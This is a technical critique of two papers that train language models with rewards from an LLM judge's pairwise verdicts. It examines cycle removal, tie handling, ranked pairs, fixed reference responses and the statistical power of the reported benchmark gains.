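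Each number is the highest score at any point in two training runs, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. The best of twenty independent scores will be about 1.9 points above a model's average if the standard deviation is one point, but only about 0.9 above if it is half a point. A developer also can't count on reaching these peaks, because finding them requires testing every checkpoint on the benchmark itself.

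The revised version replaces the exact search with the heuristic of Eades, Lin and Smyth and repeats training with five random seeds, which is a much better design. It reports these Arena-Hard scores:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles broken by deleting random verdicts | 51.6 |
| Cycles broken by reversing random verdicts | 51.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cleaned graph | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

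If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, the cleaned graph's lead of 1.3 points over the raw win rate is about two standard errors, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.66 points. With five runs per method, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the methods were equally good. The paper also makes many other comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one of them shows a gap this large by luck.

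Having an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size at the usual 5% significance level would take about a dozen runs per method. The cleaned graph leads HodgeRank by only 0.4 points, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than a hundred runs per method.

### Do ties explain the gain?

HodgeRank's score makes the results harder to interpret, because it doesn't remove cycles. As Liu and colleagues implement it, each response's reward is its wins minus its losses, divided by the group size. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is a rescaled version of the same number:

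win rate = (wins + ties/2) / (n − 1) = 1/2 + (wins − losses) / (2(n − 1))

Standardizing removes the constant and the scaling, so both rewards give every response the same advantage. In that case, the 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and the win rate is noise. A developer could then pool the two methods' ten runs, which average 52.05, and the cleaned graph's lead would shrink to 0.85 points, or about 1.4 standard errors.

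If the win-rate program instead gives no credit for ties (the paper doesn't state how it counts them), HodgeRank and the win rate would be different rewards, and better treatment of ties could account for HodgeRank's lead. But the cleaned graph also uses wins minus losses, so it would have the same advantage. Removing cycles could then explain only the remaining 0.4 points.

The comparison with raw win rates overstates the evidence for cleaning. A fair baseline would use wins minus losses with the cycles left in, and HodgeRank is the closest method in the paper.

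Even so, the cleaned graph beat the raw win rate on Arena-Hard in every setting in the first version: both trained models, four further judge prompts, three judges and four group sizes. Its lead averaged 1.3 points across the three judges and was largest, at 2.3 points, with the least capable one, as one would expect if cleaning removes errors. However, these comparisons use peak scores, and a difference in how the program counts ties would also favor the cleaned graph every time.

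The results for different judge prompts don't follow the number of cycles closely. The next table uses the cycle rates that Liu and colleagues measured in groups of four.

| Judge prompt | Cycle rate | Raw win rate | Cleaned graph | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted criteria | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 | 0.6 |
| Short, pick a winner | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 | 1.5 |
| Listed criteria, pick a winner | 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
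| Listed criteria, tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 |

Cleaning helped as much with the prompt that produced the fewest cycles as with the one that produced the most. Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.60 between Elo's scores and the cycle rate, and concluded that ordinary methods fail when judgments conflict. But with only four prompts, that correlation isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95.

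Cycles become much more common in larger groups of responses, so removing them should help more as group size increases. Liu and colleagues tested groups of four to seven and say the lead varied with group size, but they don't report that it grew. Both methods did best with six responses.

### How much does cleaning change the rewards?

If a group has no cycle, the cleaned graph gives the same rewards as raw wins minus losses. Under the judge prompts that produced the most cycles, about 94% of groups of four had none. Cycles are more common in larger groups. If errors are independent and occur at the rate implied by the cycles in groups of four, roughly a third of groups of eight contain a cycle. The rate could be higher in training, because responses from a single model tend to be similar in quality.

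When a judge's preferences contain a cycle, removing it barely changes most of the rewards. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses consistently, except that it prefers the sixth to the third. Deleting that verdict raises the third response's advantage from 0.23 to 0.45 and lowers the sixth's from −0.23 to −0.45. The other six advantages change by no more than 0.03. Such adjustments could plausibly help a little if they are usually right. But the larger model gained 2.4 points with raw win rates and 3.7 with cleaned ones, so cleaning would have to improve the model by more than half as much as all the other training did.

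The main evidence that the adjustments are usually right comes from a simulation. Liu and colleagues gave groups of eight to twelve responses a known true order and simulated a judge who was right 70–90% of the time, with independent errors. About 85% of the verdicts that the heuristic overruled were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

The simulation is more favorable than the training runs, whose groups had at most eight responses. In a larger group, more verdicts provide evidence about each pair, so errors are easier to detect. Elsewhere, the same appendix gives 50–70% as the share of deleted verdicts that are errors "in practice". The simulated judge also contradicted itself far more often, with cycles in 99% of groups.

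Groups of four show why the share falls. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge makes one error:

- If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Deleting any of the three verdicts breaks it, so even an exact search can only guess which one is wrong.
- If it prefers D to B, the same problem arises with B, C and D.
- If it prefers D to A, the result is the majority graph from the worked example. Deleting "D over A" is the only way to remove all the cycles with one deletion, so an exact search finds the error.

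If these three errors are equally common, an exact search deletes the erroneous verdict a third of the time for each of the first two and every time for the third, which averages to 56%. When the heuristic breaks ties at random, only 38% of the verdicts it deletes are errors, because it often deletes two verdicts instead of one for the third error. That error, between the best and worst responses, is probably the rarest, which would lower both figures.

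This also limits what the test of random deletion can show. When the only contradiction is a cycle of three responses, deleting a random verdict from the cycle is the same as searching for the smallest set of deletions, except for how ties are broken. The two methods can differ only in groups with overlapping cycles, yet the paper reports a gap of 1.3 points between them. The revision's scores for random deletion and random reversal are identical to those in the first version, which were peaks from two runs, so the table may mix peaks with averages.

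Liu and colleagues conclude that reversing a verdict does more harm than deleting it, because reversal scored low. But their program reverses a random verdict on each cycle, not the verdicts that the main method identifies as errors. A fairer test would delete the same verdicts in one set of runs and reverse them in another.

### Other problems with the comparison

The headline result may compare the cleaned graph with its baseline, the raw win rate, using judgments from different prompts. According to the first version, the main experiments used the plainest prompt, but according to the revision, they used the long prompt with weighted criteria. In both versions, the cleaned graph's headline score instead matches the one for the short prompt that tells the judge to pick a winner. In the first version, the cleaned graph's scores for code, mathematics and writing also match that prompt's,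 but the raw win rate's scores don't.

The Rank Centrality baseline in the revision has a more serious problem. The method takes a random walk among the responses and rewards each one according to how often the walk visits it. The walk should move from losers to winners to favor good responses, but in the algorithm that Liu and colleagues print, it moves from winners to losers. With two responses, the loser gets two thirds of the visits and the winner one third, so training would make the worse response more likely. Unless the code they ran differs from the printed algorithm, this baseline is no evidence about Rank Centrality.

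Collecting only one verdict per pair also limits which rules the experiments can compare. Kemeny's rule is then the same as Slater's, and Borda's is the same as Copeland's. Liu and colleagues did not include ranked pairs, which orders pairs by margin, but all the margins would have been equal. At best, the experiments compare an approximation of Slater's rule with Copeland's, so they can't show whether a developer who collects repeated votes should use the margins.

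### Ranked pairs with eight votes per pair

Wang and colleagues did collect repeated votes. They trained judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,500 human preferences, then used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with a group of eight responses per prompt. The next table shows their results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, for the larger judge and a trained model that writes out its reasoning. The group size and the number of votes determine the number of judge calls.

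| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score from an ordinary reward model | 0 | 33.2 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one other response | 8 | 35.8 | 10.5 hours |
| Comparisons within the group, one vote | 28 | 38.7 | 13.2 hours |
| Comparisons within the group, eight votes and ranked pairs | 224 | 40.0 | 15.2 hours |
| Eight fixed references, one vote | 64 | 39.4 | 10.6 hours |
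| Eight fixed references, eight votes | 512 | 41.3 | 11.8 hours |

Comparing responses within the group scored 2.9 points higher than the probability method, before any step to resolve cycles. Extra judge calls don't seem to explain the gain. In a test with the smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as their own methods used. It scored 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while comparing responses within the group scored 36.4.

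Eight votes and ranked pairs together added another 1.3 points. Removing ranked pairs lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and by 1.9 with the larger one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, scores fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points.

These differences all favor ranked pairs, but they are small compared with the uncertainty. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so if each counts as a win or loss, a score of 40% has a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Testing both models on the same prompts cancels part of this error, but training also varies from run to run, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars.

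The results for the larger judge suggest how large this variation is. If the test without ranked pairs started from the 40.0 run, as the description implies, eight votes without ranked pairs scored 38.1, below the 38.7 for a single vote. Extra votes should make each verdict more reliable, so this 0.6-point drop is more likely chance than a real effect. The losses attributed to removing ranked pairs may be partly chance too.

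Their program doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles either. The paper's equation rewards a response for each win, but the printed algorithm rewards it for each response ranked below it, with or without ranked pairs. Without ranked pairs, the program sorts responses by wins but still has to put tied responses in some order. In the worked example, Copeland's rule gives A and B an advantage of 1.00 each, but the program would give one 1.34 and the other 0.45, perhaps depending on their places in the list.

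Ranked pairs may therefore have done better because it used the margins to separate responses that the alternative separated arbitrarily. A developer who gives tied responses the same reward might benefit less from ranked pairs. The experiment also can't show that ranked pairs is better than Kemeny's or Borda's rule, since Wang and colleagues applied neither to the eight votes.

Their way of choosing checkpoints is sounder than using peaks. They saved the model every 100 steps, tested each checkpoint on a separate set of 500 examples, and ran the final benchmarks only on the best one.

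### Scoring against fixed reference responses

The highest score in the table came from rewarding each response for the number of reference responses it beats. A fixed model writes eight references for each prompt before training. The judge never compares the new responses with each other, so they can't form a cycle.

This avoids the conflict behind the formal results on independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the rule doesn't use direct votes between the responses it ranks. A response's reward before standardization doesn't depend on the model's other responses. If the model writes the same answer six times, the other answers keep their raw rewards, but the group's mean and standard deviation change.

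The judge can still be inconsistent. It might prefer D to A if it compared them directly, even though A beats seven references and D beats five. The program would then give A the higher reward without ever making that comparison. Near-duplicates among the references also count several times, just as near-duplicates within the group do under Copeland's rule.

The lead of 41.3 over 40.0 isn't typical. Wang and colleagues report six pairs of runs with eight votes per comparison. The runs cover two trained models, two judges, and training with and without written reasoning. The next table gives the average differences between fixed references and comparisons within the group.

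| Benchmark | Average lead of fixed references | Pairs of runs in which they led |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.1 | 3 of 6, with one tie |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.8 | 6 of 6 |
| WildBench | 1.2 | 5 of 6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.2 | 4 of 6 |
| MATH-500 | 2.0 | 6 of 6 |

Fixed references did at least as well on average on every benchmark, and clearly better on mathematics. The benchmarks tested the same six pairs of models, so the thirty results aren't independent. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a developer needs to compare every pair and then repair the cycles.

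The main complication is that, with eight responses, fixed references took 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair took 28. Both numbers are eight times as large with eight votes. Wang and colleagues found that performance generally improved with more votes and more references, so some of the lead of fixed references may come from the extra comparisons. A test with about the same number of comparisons for each method would use three or four references instead of eight.

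Training with fixed references took less time than training with comparisons within the group (11.8 hours versus 15.2), even though it used more judge calls. The paper attributes the shorter time partly to writing the references in advance, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs. But comparisons within the group need no references, so this doesn't explain the difference. The number of judge calls is probably a better guide than training time for a developer with different hardware.

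Wang and colleagues argue that references should come from a fixed model, because references from the model in training would improve along with it and keep changing the rewards. Group-relative training already removes part of this problem, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the change if stronger references lower every response's reward by the same amount. But fixed references may become too easy to beat as the model improves, which produces more ties.

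Adding references helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues found large gains with 8 or 16 references, but performance leveled off or fell slightly with 256. They suspect that the larger set contains many similar responses. A new response would tend to beat all the similar references or none of them, so the extra comparisons would add work without separating responses of different quality.

Which method takes fewer calls depends on group size. For sixteen responses, comparing every pair takes 120 calls and using eight references takes 128. For thirty-two, they take 496 and 256.
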